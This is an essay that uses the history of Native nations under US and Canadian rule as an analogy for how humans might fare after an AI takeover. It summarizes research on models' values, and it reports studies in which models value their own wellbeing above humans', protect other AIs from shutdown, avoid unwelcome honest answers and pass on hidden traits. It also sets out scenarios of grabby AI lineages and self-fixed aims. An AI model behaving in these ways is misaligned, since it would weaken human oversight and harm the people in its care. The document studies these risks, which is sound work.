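In 1877 the United States removed the Ponca, who had never fought it, from present-day Nebraska to present-day Oklahoma. Officials had mistakenly promised Ponca land to the Sioux in the treaty of 1868. More than a quarter of the Ponca died within about two years, including the son of a chief, Standing Bear. The son had asked to be buried at home, so in January 1879 Standing Bear set out north with the body and about thirty followers.

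The army arrested them that March. General George Crook disliked his orders to hold them, and by most accounts he tipped off Thomas Tibbles, a newspaper editor in Omaha. Tibbles publicized the story and found two lawyers who worked for free, one of them the chief attorney of the Union Pacific Railroad. They asked a federal judge, Elmer Dundy, for a writ of habeas corpus, which makes the government justify holding someone. The government's lawyer argued that an Indian was not a person who could ask for the writ.

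At the end of the trial, Standing Bear held out his hand. In Tibbles's account, he told Judge Dundy that his hand was a different color from the judge's, but that it would hurt if pierced, and the blood would be the same color. Dundy looked up "person" in a dictionary, found the definition "comprehensive enough, it would seem, to include even an Indian", and freed the Ponca.

*Standing Bear v. Crook* helped few others at first. Dundy reasoned partly from the fact that these Ponca had left their tribe, and the army applied the decision only to them. That October, a soldier killed Standing Bear's brother, Big Snake, while trying to arrest him in Indian Territory.

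Publicity achieved more. Standing Bear toured eastern cities with Tibbles and Susette La Flesche, a young Omaha woman who interpreted for him and gave her own speeches. The writer Helen Hunt Jackson heard them in Boston and went on to publish *A Century of Dishonor* (1881), which compared what the government had promised seven Native nations with what it then did. She sent a copy to every member of Congress. In 1881 Congress voted $165,000 to compensate the Ponca, and Standing Bear's group stayed in Nebraska. Jackson's novel *Ramona* (1884), about the mistreatment of Native people in California, sold far better than the earlier book, but many readers took it as a romance.

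The reformers were strongest in Boston and Philadelphia, where hardly anyone was still competing with Native nations for land. Britain's Aborigines' Protection Society, founded in 1837, lobbied from London for peoples whose land the colonists wanted. In an AI society, humans' best advocates might similarly be AIs that had no use for the Earth.

### Friends who chose the remedy

The Aborigines' Protection Society and a parliamentary committee grew out of the same campaign. The committee condemned settler violence and recommended official protectors for Aboriginal people, which led to Robinson's job as chief protector around Melbourne, among other results. It also advised against treaties because it believed that bargains between such unequal parties would only lead to disputes. The committee's members were sincere, and they helped to give Aboriginal people official protectors instead of treaties.

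American reformers made a more harmful mistake by supporting allotment, the division of reservations into individual plots. The Indian Rights Association, founded in Philadelphia in 1882, kept a lobbyist in Washington and sent investigators to reservations, where they exposed fraud and abuse. It also campaigned for allotment, as did most of the reformers who called themselves "friends of the Indian". Senator Henry Dawes, who had taken up the Ponca's cause, sponsored the General Allotment Act of 1887. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 48 million in 1934.

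The friends of the Indian supported dividing reservations into private plots because they had watched settlers overrun land that nations held in common, and they thought a private deed would be harder to ignore. Many Native people told them otherwise, and so did a smaller group of reformers, the National Indian Defense Association, but the friends had better access to Congress. The Indian Rights Association, which never objected to breaking up reservations as such, later helped pay for Lone Wolf's appeal to the Supreme Court because it objected to Congress breaking up the Kiowa reservation without proper consent.

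AIs that sincerely wanted to protect humans could make the same kind of error. For example, they might press everyone to become software because it is easier to back up and uses less energy. Humans would then have advocates but still lose what they most wanted to keep.

### Speaking for themselves

Indigenous people won most of their political gains in the twentieth century through their own efforts. Congress made all American Indians citizens in 1924, but Arizona and New Mexico kept many of them from voting until Native veterans of the Second World War sued and won in 1948. The National Congress of American Indians, founded in 1944, gave tribes a lobby that they ran themselves. In Washington State, Native people went to jail for fishing in defiance of state rules. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled their tribes to up to half of the catch.

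In November 1969 a group of activists, many of them students, occupied the empty prison island of Alcatraz in San Francisco Bay. They offered to buy it for $24 in glass beads and red cloth, the legendary price of Manhattan, and stayed for nineteen months. They didn't get the island, but in July 1970 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new era in which the Indian future would be "determined by Indian acts and Indian decisions". The occupation was only one cause, since President Lyndon Johnson had already called for self-determination in 1968. In 1975 Congress passed a law that let tribes take over federal programs that served them. Forrest Gerard, a Blackfeet man on the Senate's staff, helped bring it about.

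People elsewhere also won by persuading outsiders. In 1895 three Tswana rulers from southern Africa toured Britain, speaking in churches and town halls, and the British government dropped its plan to hand most of their country to Cecil Rhodes's company. Aboriginal people were only 1 or 2 percent of Australia's population in 1967, but after a decade of campaigning by Aboriginal activists and their allies, more than 90 percent of voters agreed that year to remove two discriminatory passages about Aboriginal people from the constitution.

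All these campaigns used openings that the dominant society had left and could close. From 1927 to 1951, it was a crime in Canada to raise money for First Nations' land claims without official permission.

### Which parts would an AI society have?

Standing Bear's case depended heavily on sympathy. People who knew nothing about the Ponca could understand a father taking his son's body home. An AI has no children, and no hand to compare with his. It may have read more about human grief than any person has, but experiments are needed to find out whether reading produces concern.

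Appealing to guilt is less promising. Jackson wrote to make her readers ashamed of their own government, but AIs might see no reason to be ashamed of what they had done to humans. Some might even think that humans had wronged them, since people copied, retrained and deleted their predecessors. Guilt also tends to come late. The Supreme Court upheld payment for the Black Hills 103 years after Congress took them.

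Humans might do better by appealing to shared principles. Nixon argued that federal services were part of what the government owed Native nations for their land, so it could not cancel them as it could a gift. Developers already train AIs on written principles, and humans could cite these principles to them. This would work only on AIs that cared about being consistent and could not revise the text. A principle can also be written with an exception. The Declaration of Independence states that all men are created equal, but its list of grievances refers to "merciless Indian Savages".

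Humans would start with a legal advantage that Standing Bear lacked. Judge Dundy relied on a dictionary to establish that Standing Bear was a person, but existing law already treats humans as persons and AIs as property. AIs that inherited this law would have to change it to exclude humans, though it would protect humans only if the AIs kept obeying it.

Elections helped Native nations when other voters were closely divided. In 2000, tribes campaigned against Slade Gorton, a senator from Washington State who had long opposed their treaty rights, and he lost by 2,229 votes out of about 2.5 million. A group that votes together can decide an election when the margin among all other voters is smaller than the group. With 2 percent of the vote, it can decide any contest in which the others split more closely than 50 to 48. If humans had one vote in a thousand, the AIs would have to split more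 closely than 50.0 to 49.9 for humans to decide the result.

A government can care about its reputation abroad only if there are other governments. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga leader, went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear the Haudenosaunee's complaint against Canada. Several small countries were willing to raise it, but Britain talked them out of it. Rival AI powers might criticize one another's treatment of humans, as governments do, but a single AI government would have no such critics on Earth.

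Intermarriage gave some people in the dominant society Native relatives, and it gave some Native people a way into high office. Charles Curtis, a member of the Kaw Nation, was vice president from 1929 to 1933. But as a congressman he had sponsored the 1898 law that extended allotment to the Cherokee, Creek and other nations and abolished their courts. AIs made from scans of human brains might be the nearest equivalent to relatives, and Curtis's record is a reason not to assume they would be loyal to humans.

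### Morals learned from human writing

The main substitute for human defenders would be AIs that had picked up human morality in training. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on this, and Christiano argued that even slight concern for humans might be enough. But the training data includes both Jackson's books defending Native Americans and newspapers that called for getting rid of the Sioux, so AIs could learn either attitude.

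Dilemmas about animals may show what models have absorbed about weaker beings. In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked models whom to save from a sinking boat. The models nearly always saved one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs. In other dilemmas, they had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee with a disease. When both had equal mental capacities, the eight models tested had no preference. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, six models saved the chimpanzee and two were neutral. Human participants favored the human every time.

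That result is worrying for humans, though encouraging for intelligent animals. If moral worth depends on mental capacity, a superintelligence could consider itself worth more than a person for the same reason that the models preferred the chimpanzee. That would not mean people were worth nothing, and an AI could usually save humans without giving up its own life. But these models, at least, lacked the loyalty to our own species that made people choose the human.

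Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked models to continue statements about killing, processing or eating animals. The models mostly refused when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins, but complied more than half the time for pigs, cows and chickens. They had apparently learned that harm is more acceptable when a society has a use for it. An AI society would have different uses for things, so it might also accept different harms.

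Tests of whether models prioritize humans over machines give mixed results. *ABHBench* (2026) casts the model as an android that must choose whom a runaway trolley will hit in versions of the trolley problem. Models readily sacrificed androids for humans in two versions but did not prioritize humans in a third.

### What is a human life worth to a model?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' values more systematically. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed them in pairs to 23 models, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer. For each model, they then fitted a number, or utility, to each outcome to predict its choices. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

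The same method yields exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted a curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the quantity, and worked out what quantity of one good had the same utility as a given quantity of another. By this measure GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny such rankings if someone asked it outright.

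These rates are fragile, partly because the logarithm means that a modest change in the answers can more than halve a rate. Suppose two goods both have an *a* of 1 and their values of *b* differ by 2.3. One unit of the better good is then worth *e*^2.3, or about 10, units of the other. If the difference shrinks to 1.4, the rate falls to about 4, even though the model still ranks the same good higher.

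Changes of this size are common in practice. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models made such choices during tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the typical exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47 from one task to another. Choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to context in a related test about countries.

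The wording of the question may matter even more. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) presented eight recent models with 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memories, in five question formats. About 88 percent of the differences between models' answers depended on the format. The analysis excluded three models, including Claude, that gave too few usable answers. The outcomes concerned AIs' welfare, not human lives, so the result is more a reason to distrust the method than evidence about how models value people.

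A model's choices may be more informative when it has to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they picked. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences, so the general finding of *Utility Engineering* holds up better than its exchange rates. All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. That would be a serious fault in an AI advocate for humans, which would have to tell other, powerful AIs unwelcome things.

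*Utility Engineering* reports two more hopeful findings. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force. In a trial on political preferences, retraining moved a model's values towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. Developers could perhaps strengthen a model's concern for humans in the same way, but whoever later controlled the training could weaken it.

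### Do AIs take one another's side?

AIs could value humans in the abstract and still favor one another in everyday decisions. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for such favoritism with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, models chose between a human-written description and one of its AI-written ones, without being told which was which. The table shows how often models and human raters chose GPT-4's version.

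| Item | AI models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If the models preferred GPT-4's descriptions only because they were better written, people should have preferred them just as often. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first. The experimenters showed each pair in both orders, which stops this tendency from creating a false preference but can hide part of a real one.

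*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data to test whether models preferred their own writing in particular. They chose it only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. All the models date from before 2025. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. For résumés, however, the abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred their own versions to both other models' and people's, with a self-preference of 68 to 88 percent.

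The shared taste would be worse for humans because it would put human writing at a disadvantage with every AI. If each model favored only itself, AIs would be divided, and humans could look for allies among them. Humans could get around the shared taste by having an AI write for them, much as the exiles at Wybalenna had Robert Clark write down their petition, but they would then depend on that AI.

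An AI can prefer AI prose without being loyal to other AIs. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents dividing points between two arbitrary groups favored their own group, but the favoritism disappeared when they were told that the other group was human. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, however, reports that eight leading models acted to protect another AI from being shut down without being instructed to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind has traced earlier results about models protecting themselves largely to the wording of the prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, replied that her team's prompts did not mention protecting other AIs.

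An enclave would need AIs to show similar loyalty to humans, and these results don't rule that out. Agreement among AIs may be the larger problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable. Standing Bear benefited from living among people who disagreed about Indians, so one general's orders could offend another man's conscience. If nearly all AIs think alike, either almost all of them or almost none might be friendly to humans.

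### Concern for those who already exist

An AI might care about humans because they already exist, even if it would not have chosen to create them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a superintelligence that leaves weaker minds some autonomy for that reason. Such care would be safer than a general liking for humanlike beings, which an AI might satisfy by replacing people with something it liked better. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research expects that if human-related goals survive a takeover, the AI will replace people with crude simulated humans who praise it around the clock.

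Respect for existing beings would cover AIs as well as humans. If a trillion AIs and 8 billion people counted equally, humans would be entitled to 0.8 percent of all shared resources, which would be an enormous fortune. But AIs can copy themselves, and every new copy would reduce the human share unless the rule counted only those who existed at the start. Whoever interpreted the rule would also have to decide whether it covered people's future children.

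### Seats for humans

Institutions that included both humans and AIs could give humans a voice that did not depend on anyone's sympathy. A legislature might reserve seats for humans, or a court might need a human judge's agreement to take a human's property.

Reserved seats have a mixed history. In 1936 South Africa took African voters in the Cape off the common electoral roll and gave them three seats, which only white people could hold, in an assembly of about 150. These members spoke against apartheid laws but could not stop them, and the government abolished the seats in 1960. New Zealand created four Māori seats in 1867, far fewer than the Māori population warranted, and for more than a century the members who held them seldom decided anything. After the country adopted proportional representation in 1996, governments usually needed coalition partners. The Māori Party supported the government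 from 2008 to 2017, and its leaders became ministers.

The Māori seats became powerful when larger parties needed their votes. In a mixed institution, human votes would be needed only if AIs were divided or if the rules gave humans a veto. A veto would be more valuable than a few seats, but the AIs would have a stronger reason to abolish it. Human members might also come to rely on AI advisers to understand what they were voting on, which would give the advisers much of the power.

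### Rewards from outside

If nobody in an AI society would speak for humans, someone outside it might give the AIs a reason to keep them alive. One possibility Greenblatt suggests is that the AIs eventually meet aliens, some of whom might care what happened to humanity and reward AIs that had spared it. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that AIs might keep humans alive to show aliens that the AIs can be trusted.

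The other is a party the AIs never meet. In acausal trade, two parties who cannot communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Suppose that in some other universe humans kept control of their AIs. Those humans might devote a little of their wealth to the goals of AIs like ours, but only if they predicted that such AIs would spare the humans in their power. An AI here that could work this out would have a reason to spare us, even though the two universes would never exchange messages or resources.

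Even a very small chance of a reward could be enough for an AI to preserve the Earth. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of everything it has, that chance is worth a billionth of its resources (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹). Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than that.

Outsiders might not offer resources to save humans, and the AI might not care if they did. Greenblatt concedes that nearly all outsiders might have better uses for their resources, though a tiny fraction of them could be enough, and that some AIs might give no weight to deals with parties they cannot observe. A commenter estimates about a 1 percent chance that trade with surviving humans elsewhere would save us, because such survivors would be too rare to offer much, and a 5 to 10 percent chance that trade with aliens would. The commenter argues that aliens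 would have to be not just kind but so troubled by the loss of humans in particular that a trillion happy beings somewhere else could not make up for it.

How AIs treated humans would also depend on exactly what outsiders rewarded. If outsiders rewarded AIs for keeping humans alive, the AIs could store a few brain scans and claim the reward. An outsider with other aims might reward AIs for harming humans, as a threat against someone who cared about them, and Greenblatt thinks this could lead to outcomes worse than death.

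## Does protection survive a change of rulers?

Even a people with allies in government may lose them when the government changes. Between 1887 and 1975, the United States reversed its basic policy toward Native nations four times. AI systems might replace one another far more often, or they might fix their aims permanently.

### Four reversals

Officials had set up reservations to open land to settlers without fighting for all of it, and Native nations still owned the remaining land in common. In *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs*, Butler and Gutmann put these holdings at about 156 million acres in 1881.

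Allotment began in 1887. Its supporters included the friends of the Indian, but also many people who wanted Native nations to lose their land faster, according to Perlego's *Dawes Act*. Each member of a tribe usually got 80 or 160 acres, which the government held in trust for about 25 years, according to the Department of the Interior's *Native American Ownership and Governance of Natural Resources*. After that, owners could sell their plots and had to pay local taxes on them, and many lost their land through sales or unpaid taxes. Most of the loss came from the leftover land, which the government declared "surplus" and sold or opened to homesteaders, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*.

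John Collier, who became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1933, admired Native cultures and wanted to preserve them. His Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 stopped allotment, kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely and encouraged tribes to set up governments with written constitutions. Tribes could vote on whether to accept the act, and 172 accepted it while 75 refused, including the Navajo, who had lost half their livestock to a different federal program.

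In 1953 Congress turned to termination, a policy of ending the government's special relationship with tribes. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah led the small group pushing for it, and most members of Congress knew little about Indians, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. Henry Jackson, who introduced the termination resolution in the Senate, was the son of Norwegian immigrants who refused to speak Norwegian around him, and he thought everyone should assimilate, the Native news organization ICT reports. The National Archives' *Bureau of Indian Affairs Records* quotes the resolution's aim of ending Native people's "status as wards of the United States". Congress then withdrew recognition from about 109 tribes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026), and they lost federal services and the trust protection of their land.

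President Nixon rejected termination in 1970, and a 1975 law made self-determination the official policy. The government now recognizes 575 tribes. But in the biggest land settlement, in 1971, Alaska Natives gave up claims to more than 360 million acres in return for about 45 million acres and $962.5 million.

Supporters of both allotment and termination said these policies would free Native people from dependence. So a new ruler's stated aims may be a poor guide to whether a protected people's position is about to get worse.

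### What the kinder periods gave back

Butler and Gutmann's figures show how little of the lost land came back:

| Year | Policy | Native land (million acres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Allotment begins | 136.4 |
| 1934 | Allotment ends | 49.4 |
| 1953 | Termination begins | 54.4 |
| 1970 | Termination ends | 50.3 |
| 1985 | Self-determination | 53.6 |

The last three rows leave out government-owned land. Counting it would hide the effect of termination, because the total with it included was about 55.4 million acres in both 1953 and 1970. Before 1939 the records often omitted a category of land, so small changes from year to year mean little. These totals differ slightly from the Department of the Interior's 138 million and 48 million acres. *Carcieri Crisis* (Echo Hawk, 2011) cites an older official report that gives 130 million and 49 million. By any of these figures, tribes lost more than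 three-fifths of their land in 47 years.

About 56 million acres are in trust today, so in nine decades tribes have regained, on balance, roughly a tenth of the land they lost to allotment. Acreage understates the loss, since much of the land they had left was desert. Echo Hawk quotes Collier's estimate that tribes had lost 80 percent of the value of their land.

Recovery was slow partly because the lost land had new owners, who could vote. The act of 1934 did not affect their titles, so tribes mostly had to buy land back or find unclaimed land. Some of the damage kept growing after the policy ended, as plots passed to more and more heirs. Some plots now have more than 100 owners, who may each get a few cents in rent.

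Legal status was hard to recover too. A tribe that Congress has terminated can regain recognition only through another act of Congress. The Klamath Tribes of Oregon opposed their termination, which took about 1.8 million acres according to their *Our History*. They regained recognition in 1986, but not the land. According to *Newly recognized tribes and tribes who lost their federal recognition* (2006), the former reservation was 1.2 million acres, and the tribes had about 1,300 acres in trust by 2006. The Menominee of Wisconsin got 235,000 acres back because Congress ordered it.

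Past neglect can also limit a friendlier government's power to help. The Narragansett of Rhode Island bought 31 acres in 1991 and asked the Interior Department to take the land into trust. The department agreed, but Rhode Island sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1934 act covered only tribes that were under federal jurisdiction in 1934. The Narragansett had not been, so the department could not take the land into trust.

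### The odds over many regimes

Some losses cannot be reversed. If each new regime has a 5 percent chance of letting a protected people die out, the chance that they survive *n* regimes is 0.95^*n*. That is 36 percent for 20 regimes and less than 1 percent for 100.

The result is very different if the danger fades. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves with each regime, the chance of surviving every regime, however many there are, is

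(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 0.90.

More than nine-tenths of the total risk comes from the first four regimes. But the risk has to fall quickly for protection to last. If it were 5 percent divided by the regime's number (5 percent, then 2.5, then 1.7 and so on), the chance of survival would be 83 percent after 20 regimes, 49 percent after a million, and eventually close to zero.

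Land is different because a later government can return some of it. Suppose each harsh period takes 65 percent of a people's remaining land, as allotment did, and each kind period returns a tenth of everything lost so far. A people that started with 100 acres would have 41.5 after the first cycle, 23 after the second and 17 after the third. Its holdings would then level off at about 15 acres instead of falling to nothing. (Termination took much less, about 8 percent.) Humans in an enclave could survive many such cycles if they kept enough to live on, but they could not recover from extinction.

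These calculations also treat the level of risk as known. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that every regime carries a 10 percent risk and a 50 percent chance that none carries any. The first regime's average risk is still 5 percent, but the chance of surviving 20 regimes rises from 36 percent to 56 percent. Long-run survival then depends mostly on whether regimes carry the risk at all, and AI systems that could keep their own aims from changing might settle that permanently.

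### Faster turnover, or none

Allotment lasted 47 years, reorganization 19 and termination 17. At that average pace, 20 changes of policy would take about 550 years. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, 20 generations would take ten years. AIs that designed their own successors might go through 20 generations in weeks.

Companies already replace their models constantly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) explains that companies compete on capability and price, so they always have reasons to retrain or retire models. They may even redirect requests to a different model under the same name. But a new version doesn't necessarily have new values. The paper cites a comparison in which early and late versions of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions.

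Other measurements do show values shifting. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares how successive versions in six model families ranked five values. Autonomy lost weight in every family but Grok, and honesty lost weight in four. Equity gained weight in five and safety in four. Current models ranked autonomy last and chose honesty over it 98 percent of the time. If these choices carry over to how an AI treats people in its care, later AI guardians would tend to give less weight to their wards' freedom. Most of the competing companies' models shifted in the same direction, so having many AIs would not necessarily cancel out the change.

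People still decide how to train these models, and they can change their minds, as OpenAI did when it rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. An AI that controlled its own training would have a reason to keep its aims. If it wanted to protect forests, for example, it could expect a successor that didn't care about forests to protect fewer of them. It could also do things no government can, such as storing an exact copy of itself and testing each successor against that copy.

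However, the test itself has to stay fixed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes "evaluator drift", in which the standard for judging updates changes along with the system. Suppose each generation approves a successor that gives human welfare 99 percent as much weight as it does. After 100 generations, the weight would fall to 37 percent of its original level (0.99^100), even though every successor had passed the test. Comparing each successor with the first generation would prevent this, if AIs could measure such a small difference in a mind more complex than their own.

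Fixed aims would concentrate the risk in the first regime. If each regime has a 5 percent chance of having fatal aims, the total risk over seven regimes is about 30 percent, the same as a single 30 percent risk at the start. Yet changes of government also rescued Native nations. If the Congress of 1887 had been able to fix its aims permanently, allotment would have continued until there was nothing left to divide. Humans should therefore want AIs to fix their aims only if there is good reason to think those aims are right, and humans may have to decide before they can be sure.

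### Could kind AIs be outgrown?

Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, argues in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (October 2025) that even a very favorable start would probably not last. Raemon grants optimists that early AIs are fairly kind, that experiments on weaker systems give useful warnings, and that defenses stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively. But in this scenario nobody manages to halt AI development worldwide or fully solve alignment, the problem of giving AIs the aims their developers intend, and no single authority controls the AIs.

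Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, so there would soon be many lineages with different aims. At least one would be "grabby", or determined to acquire as much as possible. Its descendants would be grabby too, and once unclaimed resources ran out, the other lineages would have to compete or shrink. This could happen quickly, because AIs might fit hundreds or thousands of years of thought into one year. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, dwindle away or be turned into software within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 unrealistically long.

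Raemon borrows part of this argument from Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time". For most of history, population growth used up any surplus, so people stayed poor. In the last few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, so rich societies can afford to look after outsiders. If minds can copy themselves in seconds, their population could catch up with wealth again.

How soon the grabby AIs would take over depends on how much kindness slows the kind AIs down. If the grabby AIs start with 1 percent of all resources, and the kind AIs' growth factor per generation is smaller by a fraction *s*, the grabby AIs will own half of everything after about ln 99/*s*, or 4.6/*s*, generations. If kindness lowers the growth factor by 1 percent, that is about 460 generations, or 15 months at one generation a day. If kindness lowers it by only a billionth, which is more than Greenblatt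 thinks an AI would give up in the long run by keeping humans alive, it is 4.6 billion generations, or more than 12 million years.

This is a serious problem for Raemon's argument if grabby AIs differ from the rest only in how they treat humans. They would probably differ in other ways too, such as breaking agreements and seizing their neighbors' property. Concern for humans could then disappear along with other scruples that slow AIs down much more. Earth would also be a larger share of the available resources early on. Even without selection against it, concern for humans could fade by chance, since keeping it would give AIs no competitive advantage.

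A patient AI could avoid the disadvantage by growing as fast as its rivals now and being kind later. This would work for most aims, but people can't go a thousand years without food, so the AI would have to store them as brain scans and bring them back afterwards.

One commenter objected that if a region of space can be defended against any attack, or isn't worth attacking, those who fall behind lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. This seems right, but an enclave would need AIs to run its defenses, and those AIs would have to stay loyal. Another commenter expected AIs to turn out well even without proof in advance. Raemon replied that the essay is not aimed at that view.

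A third commenter thinks Raemon's argument doesn't need evolution, because people did terrible things to weaker peoples whenever they had enough power. Raemon answers that a kind AI could alter itself so that it was no longer tempted. The commenter doubts it would, since few billionaires bind themselves by giving their money away now, though they could.

Raemon accepts that AIs could solve the problem by seeing the danger coming and agreeing to stop it. But they would have to agree while the AIs that cared about humans were still dominant. If they waited even a year, grabby AIs might already be too strong. Some AIs might also care about humans but not mind if their successors cared less, so they would see no reason to join. AIs smart enough to foresee all this would probably find a way to cooperate eventually, but it could be many generations too late.

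Any agreement would also need enforcement throughout the region AIs could reach, for as long as grabby AIs might appear. Hanson objects that this would take an absurd amount of power and could prevent good changes along with bad ones. One commenter compares planning such a system now to seeing an early steam engine in 1712 and trying to plan for everything that would follow, including nuclear weapons and the internet. The commenter would rather muddle through than concentrate power in today's rulers. Raemon agrees that nobody could have planned the whole industrial revolution, but thinks people can still rule out some paths that are likely to end badly.

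The United States fits part of Raemon's account, since its settlers were the grabby lineage and federal officials mostly failed to restrain them. But the country returned some land once it controlled the continent and its settlers had no rivals there. This suggests that a ruler may become more generous once it is secure, whereas Raemon's AIs would never be secure.

### What do models inherit from one another?

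AI models already pass some of their traits to later models when developers train new models on older ones' output or merge models by averaging their weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies population genetics to these lines of descent, because a growing share of what each model learns comes from earlier models.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one model can inherit traits from another through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student then tended to name the owl as its favorite animal too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, so filtering the data for bad content would not stop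 them.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers learns the same shift. When they reversed the shift inside trained students, more than half of the effect disappeared. A trait seldom passes between unrelated models because they represent ideas differently. Some traits, including a love of frogs, failed to pass even between copies of the same model.

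The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adding a small set of new ones. The effect vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the text placed before each question. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when that text matched the training text. When they removed the text, the rate fell to 13 percent, close to an untrained model's 9 percent. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it trains them for customers, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

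This is weak support for the hope that a kind generation of AIs would pass on its kindness to the next. Most of the experiments involve favorite animals, and a preference that disappears when the prompt changes would offer humans little protection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that subliminal learning involves a single round of training, whereas an AI's concern for humans would have to survive many. Models trained on other models' output can deteriorate over repeated rounds, which researchers call model collapse.

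Subliminal learning is better evidence that traits can spread unnoticed. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for such traits without knowing what they are. They have one teacher model produce data for several unrelated tasks, train a separate student on each set and compare how the students' weights change. The skills learned vary by task, but a hidden trait changes every student in nearly the same way. Exaggerating that shared change makes the trait obvious, for example by making a student mention its favorite animal in unrelated answers. Removing the change suppressed the trait and hardly affected the students' performance on their tasks.

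The method assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, which is true of a love of owls in a model that writes lists of numbers. But an AI that governed humans might need some of its attitudes toward them to do its job, and the method could then misclassify those attitudes as skill.

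## Is merging with AI a way out of protected status?

People who could not trust later AIs to protect them might try to stop needing protection by becoming partly AI. Similarly, some governments offered Indigenous people assimilation, which meant leaving protected status by taking on the dominant society's way of life and legal identity. The Cherokee adopted settler institutions as a nation and still lost their land. Canada and Australia instead offered assimilation to individual applicants.

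### Enfranchisement in Canada

In 1857 the colonial government created a procedure called enfranchisement that let a man give up his legal status as an Indian and gain the rights of other British subjects. He had to be over 21, reasonably educated, free of debt, of good moral character and able to read and write English or French. An official, a missionary and a third examiner judged whether he qualified.

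In return he got up to 50 acres of his band's reserve and a share of its money. He gave up his place in the band, and his wife and children lost their Indian status when he did, whether or not they agreed. According to *The Indian Act*, a chapter in the report of Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, a wife could regain hers only by marrying another man with Indian status.

The offer also threatened everyone who stayed, because the 50 acres would eventually leave the reserve for good. In 1858 the Oneida and other bands wrote to the governor that they were sorry "such an inducement is held out to separate our people" (quoted in Indigenous Corporate Training's *The Indian Act & the Politics of Exclusion*). Bands petitioned for repeal, and some refused to let surveyors mark out the plots.

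By 1876 only one man, Elias Hill, had completed the process. Kirkby (2020), in *Paradises Lost?*, counts 57 successful cases by 1900, not including an unknown number of wives and children. Thirty-six of the 57 came from one small band, the Wyandots of Anderdon, which had voted to let its members leave. Solomon White, the chief's son, ended up with 217 acres and a seat in Ontario's legislature. The reserve's population fell from about 98 to 10 by 1893, and officials called those who remained "stragglers".

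Most other councils turned applicants down. When an Ojibwe man applied in 1883, his council replied that he would become a white man and that it wanted no white men on the reserve. The Moravians of the Thames let three men go, but only after they gave up their claims to the band's money.

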